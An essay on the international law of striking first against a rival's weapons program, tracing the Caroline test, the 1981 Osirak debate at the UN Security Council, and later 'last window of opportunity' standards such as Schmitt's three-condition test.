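# Imminence and the last-window argument: claims of self-defence against weapons programs, from Osirak to AI

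## The rules a state must meet to use force first

International law forbids states to use force against one another unless the United Nations Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Terry Gill, a scholar of military law, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that no other legal basis is generally accepted. A government that wants to destroy a rival's reactor before it yields a weapon therefore has to claim self-defence if it cannot get the Council's approval.

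Governments that strike a rival's weapons program first tend to think they must act before a strike would no longer work, for example because the rival has moved the weapon under a mountain. Lawyers call the period just before that point the last window of opportunity. Under the traditional legal test, however, a state may use force first only if an armed attack is about to begin. That attack may come ten years after the window closes, or never. This mismatch became apparent when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and it arose again with the Israeli strike in Syria in 2007 and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. Some writers now raise it about a rival state's artificial-intelligence project.

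### The Charter's ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945, bars member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides legal disputes between states, held that the same ban exists in customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and what they believe the law to be. The Court also noted that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, had described the ban as a conspicuous example of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement.

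Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but only until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. A state that relies on the article must report to the Council immediately. The report, known as an Article 51 letter, is often the clearest record of the legal claim the state meant to make. The International Court of Justice has held that, under customary law, a missing letter does not by itself make the force unlawful but may be a sign that the state did not believe its own claim.

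The Court narrowed the exception by reserving the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Sending armed bands across a border can qualify if the operation is large enough, but supplying rebels with weapons does not. On that reasoning, a government that builds a weapon on its own soil has not yet committed an armed attack, so a strike on its program has to be justified by an attack still to come.

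Whether Article 51 leaves room for that depends partly on how it was drafted. In *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a study for the Institut de Droit international, an association of international lawyers, Roucounas (2007) recalled that the 1944 proposals for the Charter did not mention self-defence. At the San Francisco conference a year later, some delegations wanted the text to let a victim act alone if the Security Council failed to "repel or forestall" an aggressor. Roucounas cautiously concluded that the drafters meant self-defence as an exception to the general ban on force, which favours a narrow reading. The word "forestall" gives slight support to a broader one.

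The Security Council may authorise force against a "threat to the peace" long before any attack is near, a power that Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, treats as beyond dispute. In 2004 the High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which the UN Secretary-General had set up, said that states with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Council. If the Council refused, there would be "by definition, time to pursue other strategies", such as negotiation and deterrence. A government that expects an event to end its chance of a successful strike will reject that premise, because it may have only weeks to act even if any attack is years away. The Panel considered only the time before an attack. Any of the five permanent members can also veto authorisation. Nicholas Tsagourias, who quotes the Panel in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Actions in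 Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (2025), concedes that an appeal to the Council in its present state would probably be futile.

### The Caroline

Discussions of when a state may use force before it is attacked usually start with an incident on the Niagara River. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, an armed group that included many US nationals occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side, and attacked the mainland from it. On 29 December an American steamer, the Caroline, carried men and supplies to the island from New York. The local British commander, Colonel McNab, planned to destroy the ship at the island. By nightfall it had returned to the American shore, but he attacked anyway. Nobody on board resisted. The raiders killed two people, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls.

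Britain called this self-defence and the matter rested until 1840, when New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, for his part in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, renewed the American protest in a letter of 24 April 1841. He wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive".

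Each phrase adds a requirement. "Instant" means that the need to act exists now. "Overwhelming" means that the danger must be more than a serious worry. "No choice of means" rules out force while a warning or a negotiation might still work. "No moment for deliberation" means that the attack is so close that the defender cannot wait to see what happens. Craig Forcese, in *The Law of the Day*, a chapter of his book on the affair, places "overwhelming" and "no choice of means" under the modern heading of necessity, "nothing unreasonable or excessive" under proportionality, and "no moment for deliberation" under imminence. This temporal sense of imminence is awkward for a government that bombs a weapons program, since it has usually deliberated for months.

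Scholars disagree about how much authority the formula deserves. Jennings (1938), in *The Caroline and McLeod Cases*, credited the affair with turning self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine. Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, answers that Webster never meant to write a general rule. Webster was protesting against force on the soil of a country at peace, and commentators began applying his sentence to all self-defence only after 1945. Kearley argues that this broad reading produces absurd results, such as requiring an invaded state to exhaust negotiation before it fights back. But his argument does little to help a state that bombs a reactor abroad, because force on the territory of a country at peace is close to what Webster was protesting against. The *Caroline* raid itself may have failed the test. Forcese, in *The Merits of the Case*, cites a historian who thought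 that it "hardly met the requirements".

### Three positions on striking first

The term "pre-emption" has no settled meaning in this debate. Officials often use it for any first strike, Tsagourias uses "pre-emptive" for force against an imminent attack, and Deeks uses it for force against attacks that fall between imminent and remote. Clearer terms are "anticipatory self-defence" when an attack is imminent and "preventive self-defence" when a danger may later grow into an attack.

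On the strictest view, a state may not use force first and must wait until an armed attack occurs. Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup held this position, and its supporters rely on the plain words of Article 51. They also argue that a clear rule is harder to abuse than a vague one, leaves the Security Council to settle disputes about threats, and avoids a spiral in which each state strikes first because it fears the other will. Yet even Brownlie allowed force in some circumstances against operations that looked offensive but had not yet produced an attack. Deeks considers the strict view a minority position today, and few governments would accept a duty to do nothing while a rival fuels its missiles.

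A larger camp accepts anticipatory self-defence. Its members take the word "inherent" in Article 51 to mean the right as it stood before 1945, including Webster's test from the Caroline case, and they add that the war-crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited that test. Their standard example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel met little criticism at the UN. The High-Level Panel also accepted anticipatory self-defence in 2004, as did the Institut de Droit international in a 2007 resolution that Roucounas prepared, which allows self-defence against an "actual or manifestly imminent" attack. The resolution passed by 32 votes to none, with one abstention.

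The case for requiring imminence is partly practical. Matthew Waxman, whom Deeks quotes, argues that a state that must wait until a specific attack is close will probably have tried other means by then and is less likely to have misread its adversary. But supporters of the requirement disagree about what "imminent" means. Michael Doyle has observed that almost no historical use of force satisfies Webster's conditions, and some lawyers now consider the gravity of a threat and the remaining chances to stop it as well as the time left. This broader reading gave the last-window argument its legal form.

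Preventive self-defence has the fewest defenders. Commentators often attribute it to the United States, whose 2002 National Security Strategy claimed a right to act against weapons of mass destruction even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Some scholars accept preventive self-defence because they regard the Charter's rules on force as defunct. Tsagourias offers a more careful version in his Lieber Institute article on Israel's strikes against Syrian military sites after the fall of the Assad government. He distinguishes threats, which a state can calculate from its adversary's capabilities and intentions, from risks, which may be unlikely but enormously harmful. He thinks some risks can justify force, but warns that decision-makers could fall into "permanent anticipation".

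Gill objects in his Lieber Institute article that dropping the requirement of a reasonably near attack would make self-defence "virtually synonymous with preventive war". The Institut's resolution likewise finds no basis in law for preventive self-defence. Supporters of preventive self-defence have a fair point that all self-defence involves prediction. As Deeks notes, even the victim of a completed attack needs force only if it expects another. But that victim faces an adversary that has already shown its willingness to attack, while a state acting preventively does not.

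### Necessity and proportionality

Two further conditions apply under any view of timing. Necessity requires that no peaceful alternative would avert the attack, and proportionality requires that the defensive force not exceed what is needed to avert it. Both conditions come from customary international law; Article 51 does not explicitly impose either on the defending state. The Institut's resolution treats both as essential.

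For a weapons program, necessity depends on whether inspections, sanctions or talks could still succeed. The last-window argument fits most naturally here, because a state has a reason not to give diplomacy another year if a strike will be useless next month. But a closing window shows only that the state would lose something by waiting. The state must still prove that its rival intends to attack.

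A government's own conviction that force is necessary does not settle the matter either. A friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua made an exception for measures necessary to protect a party's "essential security interests". The International Court of Justice considered whether that exception could excuse American acts against Nicaragua, and held that necessity was not only a matter of the party's subjective judgment. It found no evidence that Nicaraguan policies had become a threat in May 1985, when the United States imposed a trade embargo, because the United States had already been criticising the same policies for four years. The Court was interpreting a treaty clause and not the law of self-defence, but its reasoning applies easily to a government that suddenly declares a long-standing program intolerable.

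The clearest statement on proportionality comes from the International Court of Justice (2005), which remarked that Uganda's seizure of airports and towns many hundreds of kilometres from its border, during its war in the Congo, did not seem proportionate to the cross-border raids it complained of. By that standard, a raid on a single facility is easier to justify than a campaign against a whole state.

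### What the International Court has decided

The International Court of Justice has never ruled on whether a state may strike before it is attacked. In the Nicaragua case, the United States justified its support for the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government, as collective self-defence, meaning help for other states under attack. The Court rejected this justification by twelve votes to three. It expressed no view on responding to an imminent attack, because both sides had argued only about attacks that had already occurred.

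The International Court of Justice repeated the reservation in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, its 2005 judgment on Uganda. Ugandan troops had advanced deep into the country from August 1998, and Uganda insisted that it was responding to past attacks, not anticipating new ones. The court was sceptical because an internal document of the Ugandan High Command referred to securing "legitimate security interests", and only one of the document's five objectives concerned acts that had already taken place. The judges found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebel attacks. They also refused to rely on an undated, unsigned military intelligence report, which should worry any state that relies on secret intelligence to justify bombing a weapons program.

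In paragraph 148 of the judgment, the Court said that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force "to protect perceived security interests" beyond the article's strict limits, and that a worried state has other means, above all the Security Council. Opponents of preventive strikes quote this passage more than any other in the judgment, and some commentators read it as a rejection of preventive self-defence. In his Lieber Institute article, Tsagourias disagrees, because protecting security interests and defending against an armed attack are different things. He is right that the Court cannot have decided against anticipatory self-defence here, since it had just declined to discuss imminent attacks. But the paragraph is much harder to reconcile with a claim that rests only on a rival's growing strength, with no particular attack expected.

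### How customary law changes

With no ruling on first strikes, states argue from precedent, and the value of a precedent depends on how customary law forms. A customary rule requires a general practice and opinio juris, the belief of states that the law permits or requires that practice. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that compliance need not be perfect if states generally follow the rule and treat departures as breaches. A state that departs from a rule while claiming one of its exceptions confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. A state that asserts a new right may begin to change the law, but only if other states share the claim in principle. The Court also said it could not attribute to governments legal views they had not put forward themselves, and it treated American statements about ideology and armaments as statements of policy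 rather than law.

The legal effect of a raid on a weapons program therefore depends on what the attacker claims and how other governments respond. A state that bombs a reactor and writes to the Council that an attack was imminent has, on the Court's account, confirmed that the law requires imminence. If it adds that an attack is imminent whenever the last chance to stop it is about to pass, and enough governments agree, the rule's wording stays the same but its meaning changes. Condemnation counts against the wider definition, and lawyers disagree about what silence means. Gill argues in his Lieber Institute article that neither silence nor an expression of "understanding" counts as opinio juris. He adds that a new exception to a peremptory norm would need the acceptance of all states or an overwhelming majority of them, which he considers unlikely. A government seeking support has good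 reason to argue for a wider definition of imminence, because that looks like a smaller request than a new exception.

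## Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor

Israel argued for a wider right of self-defence before the Security Council in June 1981, days after its air force had destroyed a nuclear reactor outside Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor for Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha. Iraq called it Tamuz-1 and Israel called it Osirak, which became the usual name. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in civil use. Israel had not joined the treaty.

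On the evening of Sunday 7 June, Israeli aircraft crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace and bombed the reactor, which was nearly finished. The raid killed several Iraqis and a French technician. Iraq complained the next day to the Council, which held nine meetings on the complaint between 12 and 19 June. Israel admitted the raid, so the argument was almost entirely about whether it counted as self-defence.

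### Israel's argument

Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador to the UN and an international lawyer by profession, presented the legal case at the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981) on 12 June and defended it a week later. He did not number his points, but his argument has five premises:

1. Iraq considers itself at war with Israel and denies Israel's right to exist.
2. Iraq wants Osirak in order to make nuclear weapons.
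3. Israel has tried to stop the project through diplomacy and has failed.
4. Osirak will start running within weeks, and bombing it after that would spread lethal radioactive fallout over Baghdad.
5. Article 51 does not oblige a state to wait for a first blow that may destroy it.

Blum concluded that Israel had exercised its inherent right of self-defence.

He had plenty of evidence that Iraq was hostile. Iraq had joined the war against Israel in 1948 and refused to sign an armistice in 1949, when Egypt, Lebanon, Jordan and Syria signed one. It fought Israel again in 1967 and 1973, and rejected the Council's ceasefire call in 1973. In February 1980 Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, proclaimed a charter that renounced force between states but made an exception for Israel, on the ground that Israel was not a state.

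Blum told the UN Security Council that Israel had repeatedly asked the European suppliers to stop helping Iraq, had asked friendly governments to press them, and had raised the matter in the General Assembly. Several of Iraq's neighbours had complained to the suppliers as well. He said work on the Iraqi program had sped up in the meantime.

### What the reactor was for

Blum's evidence about the reactor's purpose was circumstantial. By his account, Iraq first tried, in 1974, to buy a 500-megawatt reactor of a type developed to make plutonium for weapons. After the supplier refused, Iraq accepted a research reactor that Blum rated at 70 megawatts and the IAEA at 40. It insisted on fuel enriched to 93 per cent, which is weapons grade, and turned down a less dangerous fuel. It also bought an Italian hot cell, a laboratory where technicians could separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. Iraq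 had a great deal of oil and no commercial nuclear power program. Blum estimated that Iraq would have been able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, either three or four bombs from the fuel itself or one plutonium bomb a year.

Sigvard Eklund, the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) on 19 June that his inspectors had last visited in January and had accounted for all the nuclear material. He described two ways Iraq could cheat. It could remove fuel elements and extract the uranium, but inspectors counted and identified each element, so they would easily notice a loss. It could also surround the core with a blanket of natural or depleted uranium and make perhaps 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, but Eklund thought an ordinary visual inspection would reveal the blanket.

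France also rejected the accusation. Its ambassador, Jacques Leprette, told the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981) that it would be absurd for a country wanting a bomb to start with a reactor like this one, because centrifuges or a natural-uranium reactor would be simpler. His argument is somewhat weaker if, as Blum claimed, Iraq had tried in 1974 to buy a reactor much better suited to making a bomb.

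Blum's strongest evidence was about the weakness of inspections. He relied on a memorandum that three French scientists had given their government in May. They pointed out that a state could reject particular inspectors, that Osirak would receive only three or four routine visits a year, and that inspectors could look only at what the state had declared. In November 1980, early in its war with Iran, Iraq had told the IAEA that inspectors could not come to Baghdad for the time being. Blum also quoted a press report in which an unnamed source at the agency said that many of his colleagues thought Iraq probably meant to make nuclear weapons one day.

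Israel's intelligence on the site itself was weaker. Israeli officials claimed that the raid destroyed a hidden laboratory 40 metres under the reactor, a figure they later corrected to four. Eklund replied that the inspectors knew the room well. It housed the machinery for the control rods, and a thick concrete ceiling lined with steel made it useless for producing plutonium. The evidence as a whole justified a suspicion that Iraq wanted the option of a bomb, but it did not show that Iraq had begun to make one.

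### The reactor's start date as the deadline

Early in his speech to the UN Security Council, Blum said that Osirak would start operating within a few weeks and no later than the beginning of September. Later, not very consistently, he said Israel had learned that there was less than a month to go. In his argument, the start-up explained why Israel had to act in June 1981, and so it took the place of an imminent attack. He gave no date on which Iraq would attack or decide to attack. Without the start-up claim, his premises describe an enemy that might have a nuclear weapon in about four years, which would be a case for preventive self-defence.

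Under the last-window argument, the window for a strike would close when the reactor started. Israel's aircraft could have hit a running reactor as easily as an idle one, but Blum argued that Israel would not want to, because the fallout might harm tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in Baghdad. He said that Israel had spared Iraq's two smaller reactors, which were already operating, for the same reason. This is a respectable reason for acting early, since a state that must use force should do so when it will kill the fewest people. But the deadline was less sharp than Blum suggested. The longer a reactor runs and the higher its power, the more radioactive material builds up in it, so the danger to Baghdad would have grown gradually after the first day.

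The deadline also suited only the plutonium route to a bomb, which required a running reactor. Iraq could instead try to use the reactor's uranium fuel, which would arrive before the reactor started. Leprette told the UN Security Council that highly enriched fuel became unsuitable for explosives once a reactor had begun to irradiate it. If so, starting Osirak would have made the uranium route harder, although the French scientists thought that Iraq could still use slightly irradiated fuel.

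Blum gave inconsistent figures for the uranium. On 12 June he said Iraq had received 12 kilograms and that 36 would be enough for a bomb. On 19 June he cited the scientists' conclusion that Iraq already had enough for two bombs. If they were right, destroying the reactor did not by itself remove the most immediate danger. IAEA inspectors who went to Tuwaitha after the raid could not approach the damaged store because they suspected it contained unexploded bombs.

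### How other governments answered

Saadoon Hammadi, Iraq's foreign minister, told the UN Security Council that the claim of self-defence had no basis in fact or law, and he spent most of his speech on the facts. Iraq had accepted inspections, while Israel had refused them for its own reactor at Dimona, where he said it had been making weapons since the 1960s. He recalled that Iraq had warned the Council in July 1980 that Israel was preparing an air strike, and he asked for mandatory sanctions.

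Almost every speaker condemned the raid, but on different legal grounds. Spain and Mexico held that no state may use force in self-defence before an armed attack. Spain's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Article 51 limits the right to cases of armed attack, and that a right of preventive action would make each state "judge, party and policeman" over others. Mexico's ambassador, who was presiding that month, said the Charter had permanently abolished the idea of preventive war. On this view, Blum's evidence about the reactor was irrelevant, since even proof of an Iraqi plan to attack would not have justified the raid.

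Other governments applied a test of imminence and found that Israel had failed it. Sir Anthony Parsons of the United Kingdom told the UN Security Council that Israel had not been responding to an armed attack and that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity". That phrase comes from Webster's formula in the Caroline case, and Parsons would have had little reason to apply it if he thought self-defence always required a completed attack. At the Council's *2284th Meeting* (1981), Niger's ambassador called the raid aggression because no one had proved beyond doubt that Israel faced an imminent attack. Neither government formally endorsed anticipatory self-defence, but both argued as though an imminent attack would have changed their judgment.

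Uganda used both arguments. Its ambassador, Olara Otunnu, told the UN Security Council that the Caroline test was the customary rule and that Israel plainly could not meet it, because Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, and the commander of the air force had both described many months of planning and rehearsal, which left ample time for deliberation. Otunnu also said that Article 51 explicitly requires an armed attack, and that he could recall no case in which the Council had accepted a plea of self-defence without one. His point about rehearsal is weaker than it sounds, because a prudent government may rehearse for months against an attack that becomes imminent only at the end. The harder question for Israel was whether anything other than the reactor's start-up had become imminent on 7 June.

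Ireland's ambassador, Noel Dorr, took that question furthest at the UN Security Council's *2283rd Meeting* (1981). He accepted that Israel had real enemies and that a formal state of war had existed between it and Iraq since 1948. He noted the argument that modern weapons require self-defence to cover imminent attacks, but did not say whether he agreed, because he thought Israel's claim went far beyond it. Israel was predicting that Iraq would secretly build a bomb within three to five years despite the inspections, and then use it on Israel. Dorr found the second prediction improbable, since the explosion would also kill Arabs in the West Bank, Jordan and Lebanon. Even if both predictions were right, he said, the resulting definition of self-defence would be "virtually unlimited", because each state would judge for itself which future dangers justified an attack.

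He added that the same rule would let Iraq bomb Israel, which many people believed already had nuclear weapons. Blum might have replied that Israel had not threatened to destroy Iraq, but then the legal test would depend on the character of the government. Dorr had already warned that a state could then justify an attack by its dislike of another's regime. He also said that at least three times since 1945 a state must have been strongly tempted to strike a rival that was about to acquire nuclear weapons, and each time it had held back.

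The United States objected on narrower grounds. Jeane Kirkpatrick, its ambassador, joined in condemning the raid but told the UN Security Council that her government thought it unlawful because Israel had "failed to exhaust peaceful means". This objection concerns necessity and contradicts Blum's third premise but not the other four, so it is compatible with the view that Israel could lawfully have bombed Osirak once it had exhausted peaceful means. Kirkpatrick also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel might sincerely have believed the strike was defensive.

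She did not say which peaceful means remained, but Japan's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Israel should have taken its suspicions to the IAEA, and the Philippines made a similar point the next day. Blum thought the agency's inspections were too weak to be of much use. But according to Eklund, the IAEA had planned a regular inspection for early June and postponed it to the end of the month only because of meetings in Vienna. If Osirak had started as late as September, inspectors would have had time to make that visit first.

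Blum responded to the lawyers on 19 June by attacking the Caroline test. He told the UN Security Council that it was absurd to apply a rule from the 1830s to a state facing nuclear destruction. The right of self-defence had stayed the same, he said, but its scope had widened as weapons became more destructive. He did not propose a replacement for Webster's formula. His argument gives some reason to relax the requirement that an attack be only moments away, since a single nuclear strike could end a small country, but it does not establish how many years ahead a government may act.

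### What the Council and the General Assembly decided

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 487* on 19 June 1981 by fifteen votes to none. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of accepted standards of conduct between states. It called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future and to urgently place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. It also recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, described the attack as a serious threat to the inspection system, and considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress".

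The Security Council's members quoted Article 2(4) in the resolution but did not mention Article 51 or self-defence. They therefore rejected Israel's claim without giving a reason, so Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States could vote for the same text on three different readings of the law. The vote shows that all fifteen governments thought the strike unlawful, but not whether they thought self-defence covers an imminent attack.

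The Council imposed no sanctions and did not call the raid an act of aggression, although Uganda had wanted it to. It set no sum for compensation and created no body to collect it. Hammadi blamed the American veto, telling the Council that the resolution would have been much stronger without it. The Soviet Union and Tunisia also complained that the text was too mild. Ireland had doubted whether mandatory sanctions would be wise in so tense a region. Blum rejected the resolution and said that Israel would treat it with "the respect it deserves".

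In November, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 36/27, which condemned Israel for an act of aggression, by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions. Only Israel and the United States voted against it. Unlike the Security Council, the Assembly called the raid aggression, but its resolution could not require Israel to pay compensation or other states to impose sanctions.

Israel turned its justification for the strike into a standing policy. Hammadi reported that Begin had vowed at a press conference on 10 June to attack the reactor again if Iraq began to rebuild it. Panama's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Begin had promised to do the same whenever Israel thought it necessary. At the same meeting, Yemen's ambassador called this the "Begin doctrine", a name still used for Israel's policy of not letting hostile states in its region acquire nuclear weapons.

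As a legal position, Begin's doctrine went further than Blum's speeches, which claimed that a particular reactor would soon be out of reach. Begin's promise set no such condition, so a future government could act on it even when it could still strike later. The Council's demand that Israel give up "threats" as well as acts responded directly to Begin.

### Scholars for and against the strike

Of the lawyers Blum cited for his fifth premise, he relied most on Sir Humphrey Waldock, then president of the International Court of Justice. In lectures at The Hague in 1952, Waldock had said that it would be a "travesty" of the Charter's purposes to require a state to let its attacker strike the first and perhaps fatal blow. Blum quoted the sentence at both meetings. At the second, Iraq's delegate Riyadh al-Qaysi read the UN Security Council the words around it. Waldock had said that a state must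 first take a grave threat to the UN, and could use force only if the UN failed to act adequately and the attack became "manifestly imminent". He had also tied this right to "the strict doctrine of the Caroline", which Blum had called absurd that morning. The omitted lines suggest that Waldock would have criticised the strike.

Blum's other authorities helped him only a little more. Derek Bowett of Cambridge had written that no state can be expected to await an initial attack that may destroy its capacity to resist. Stephen Schwebel, a judge of the International Court, had argued against reading Article 51 to exclude anticipatory self-defence in all circumstances. Myres McDougal of Yale had complained in 1963 that the strict reading would turn threatened states into "sitting ducks". These are good arguments against the position of Spain and Mexico, but they don't settle how near an attack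 must be, and a defender of the Caroline test could accept all three. Morton Kaplan and Nicholas Katzenbach came closer to Israel's case when they asked whether a state must allow its enemy the advantages of "military build-up" as well as surprise attack, although they too had in mind a surprise nuclear blow that might bring total destruction.

Later defenders looked for legal ground that did not depend on imminence. Anthony D'Amato, an American international lawyer, argued in *Israel's Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor* (1983) that Israel had not broken Article 2(4), because it had taken no Iraqi territory and had left Iraq's political independence intact. If he was right, Israel did not need to claim self-defence, and the reactor's start date was irrelevant. But Article 2(4) also forbids force that conflicts in any other way with the UN's purposes, and the fifteen members of the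 Security Council had quoted the whole provision before finding a clear violation. D'Amato's reading would allow a state to bomb any foreign factory, as long as it took no territory and left the other state's political independence intact.

Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, instead defended the raid as one more operation in an existing war. In his book *War, Aggression and Self-Defence*, he argued that Israel and Iraq had been at war since 1948 and had never made peace or an armistice. This is an early form of the ongoing-conflict argument. Blum had hinted at it when he complained that Arab states wanted Israel to observe the law of peace while they claimed the privileges of war.

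Otunnu had already answered Blum on this point by citing the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, which treats the bombardment of another state's territory as aggression "regardless of a declaration of war". Mexico's ambassador added that the absence of normal relations cannot make force lawful. Dinstein could reply that the definition concerns the start of a war, while this one had begun with Iraq's attack in 1948. But Iraq had last taken part in a war against Israel in 1973. If that war could still justify an air raid after eight years without fighting, it would also have allowed Iraq to bomb Dimona without warning.

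## How the last window of opportunity became a test of imminence

Blum had rejected the Caroline test without proposing another. American officials and lawyers began to write a replacement two decades later, after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. They disagreed about whether a grave enough threat could justify a first strike by itself or the state also had to be running out of time to stop a particular attack.

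### The 2002 National Security Strategy

President George W. Bush announced the change at the West Point military academy in June 2002, when he said that a country that waits for threats to "fully materialize" will have waited too long. The legal argument followed in September in *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's new National Security Strategy. It began from the familiar position that a state may strike first at forces that present an imminent danger of attack. Lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. The White House argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would give no such sign, because they would rely on weapons they could hide easily and use without warning. It therefore wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these adversaries.

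This is reasonable so far, since lawyers have to look for other signs if attackers no longer mass their tanks on a border. But the White House went much further, arguing that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of the attack. The strategy set no minimum probability of attack, so a government could apply this sliding scale to any sufficiently terrible weapon. It also did not require that the government be about to lose its chance to act.

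O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, observed that the administration had stretched pre-emption to cover preventive war. In October 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, offered some reassurance, saying that the justified cases would always be few and that the risks of waiting must "far outweigh the risks of action". The administration nonetheless repeated its broad claim of pre-emption in its 2006 strategy.

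The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 tested whether other governments would accept the sliding scale of imminence. Congress applied this reasoning without naming it when it authorised the war, citing the high risk that Iraq would use weapons of mass destruction or give them to terrorists, and the "extreme magnitude of harm" that would result. But *The Challenge to Jus ad Bellum* (Magi, 2022) recounts that the coalition formally argued that Iraq had materially breached the disarmament terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and that this breach had revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. The governments that supported the invasion relied on the same argument.

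Most states condemned the war. Malaysia did so on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, and Iran and Lebanon expressly rejected preventive self-defence. The United States and Australia had asserted the wider right in policy statements, but the coalition did not base its formal case on that right. Few governments showed signs of accepting it either, so the war did little to make it customary law.

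### Schmitt's three conditions

Schmitt (2003) supplied the limit that the White House had left out. *Preemptive Strategies in International Law* argues that a state may defend itself because other states might not help in time, but that the requirement of imminence rules out force while peaceful means might still work. Schmitt concluded that the right to strike first should grow as the defender's options narrow, so a weak state may act sooner than a strong one that faces the same threat. On this view, a state may also attack a terrorist group long before a planned attack if it is unlikely to find the group again.

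He turned this reasoning into a standard. A first strike is lawful if it comes in the "last possible window of opportunity" before an attack that is almost certain to occur, and if the aggressor has "irrevocably committed itself to attack". Schmitt spelled out the need for capability when he returned to the test in Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), an article for the Lieber Institute's online journal. The full test has three conditions:

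1. **Commitment:** the adversary has irrevocably committed itself to an armed attack.
2. **Capability:** the adversary has the capability to carry out that attack.
3. **Last chance:** the defender must act now or lose its ability to defend itself effectively.

If any of them is missing, Schmitt classes the strike as preventive, and it has no legal basis unless the Security Council authorises it.

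The last-chance condition restrains the defender as well as helping it, because a state that could strike just as well next month has to wait. Schmitt's 2003 article also requires the defender to be certain beyond reasonable doubt that no peaceful means would work, and that the Security Council would fail to act or act without success. The 2002 strategy contained no comparable standard of proof, although Schmitt shared its view that many new adversaries might be impossible to deter.

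Both approaches have old roots. Schmitt quoted Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist who wrote in 1758 that a state may forestall a danger in proportion to its probability and seriousness. That is close to the sliding scale of 2002, except that Vattel counted probability as well as gravity. Hugo Grotius, whom Schmitt also quoted, was stricter. He wrote in 1625 that nobody may kill a man who has formed a plot but is not about to carry it out, unless it is certain that the danger cannot be avoided any other way. Grotius thought that delay usually brings new remedies, whereas a defender who relies on the last window has to show that delay would remove the last remedy.

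### From a scholar's article to government policy

The UN's High-Level Panel rejected the American method in *A more secure world* (2004). It accepted anticipatory self-defence but did not favour "the rewriting or reinterpretation of Article 51". The Panel paired "imminent" with "proximate", so it evidently meant imminent in time. It acknowledged that acting early might do less harm, for instance by avoiding the fallout from a bombed reactor, as Israel had argued about Osirak, but said such cases should go to the Security Council.

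A year later, a group of British lawyers accepted part of what the Panel had rejected. Wilmshurst (2005) published their conclusions in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, usually called the Chatham House Principles after the London institute that issued it, although the institute itself takes no position. The lawyers concluded that whether an attack is imminent depends on the nature of the threat and on the possibility of "dealing effectively with it at any given stage". Relevant factors include the gravity of the attack, the adversary's capability and record of past attacks, the victim's geography and the risk of misjudging the danger. They distinguished an adversary that has weapons of mass destruction from one that has only materials or parts for them. Their principles cover threats from both states and terrorist organisations.

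Under this contextual approach to imminence, a strong showing on one Chatham House factor may make up for a weak showing on another. Schmitt's test instead sets conditions, and a strike that fails any of them is unlawful.

The next two texts concerned only terrorists. In 2012 Eric Holder, the US Attorney General, explained when the government could treat an individual as an imminent threat. In the passage that Schmitt quotes in Articles of War, Holder said officials had to consider "the relevant window of opportunity to act" and the chance of heading off future attacks. He said the president did not have to wait for a "theoretical end-stage of planning", when the time, place and manner of an attack become clear. This brought the last window into official American policy, but as a reason to kill particular people, not to bomb another country's laboratories.

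Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in the same year on self-defence against "non-state actors". Principle 8 lists five considerations:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity
- its likely scale and the harm it would do
- the likelihood of other opportunities for effective action that would cause less collateral harm

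The last item applies the last-window argument to civilian harm, since a state may have to act while it can still avoid killing many civilians. Bethlehem also wrote that a state need not know where an attack will happen or its exact form if it has a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that one is imminent. The 2002 strategy had allowed similar uncertainty without requiring an objective basis.

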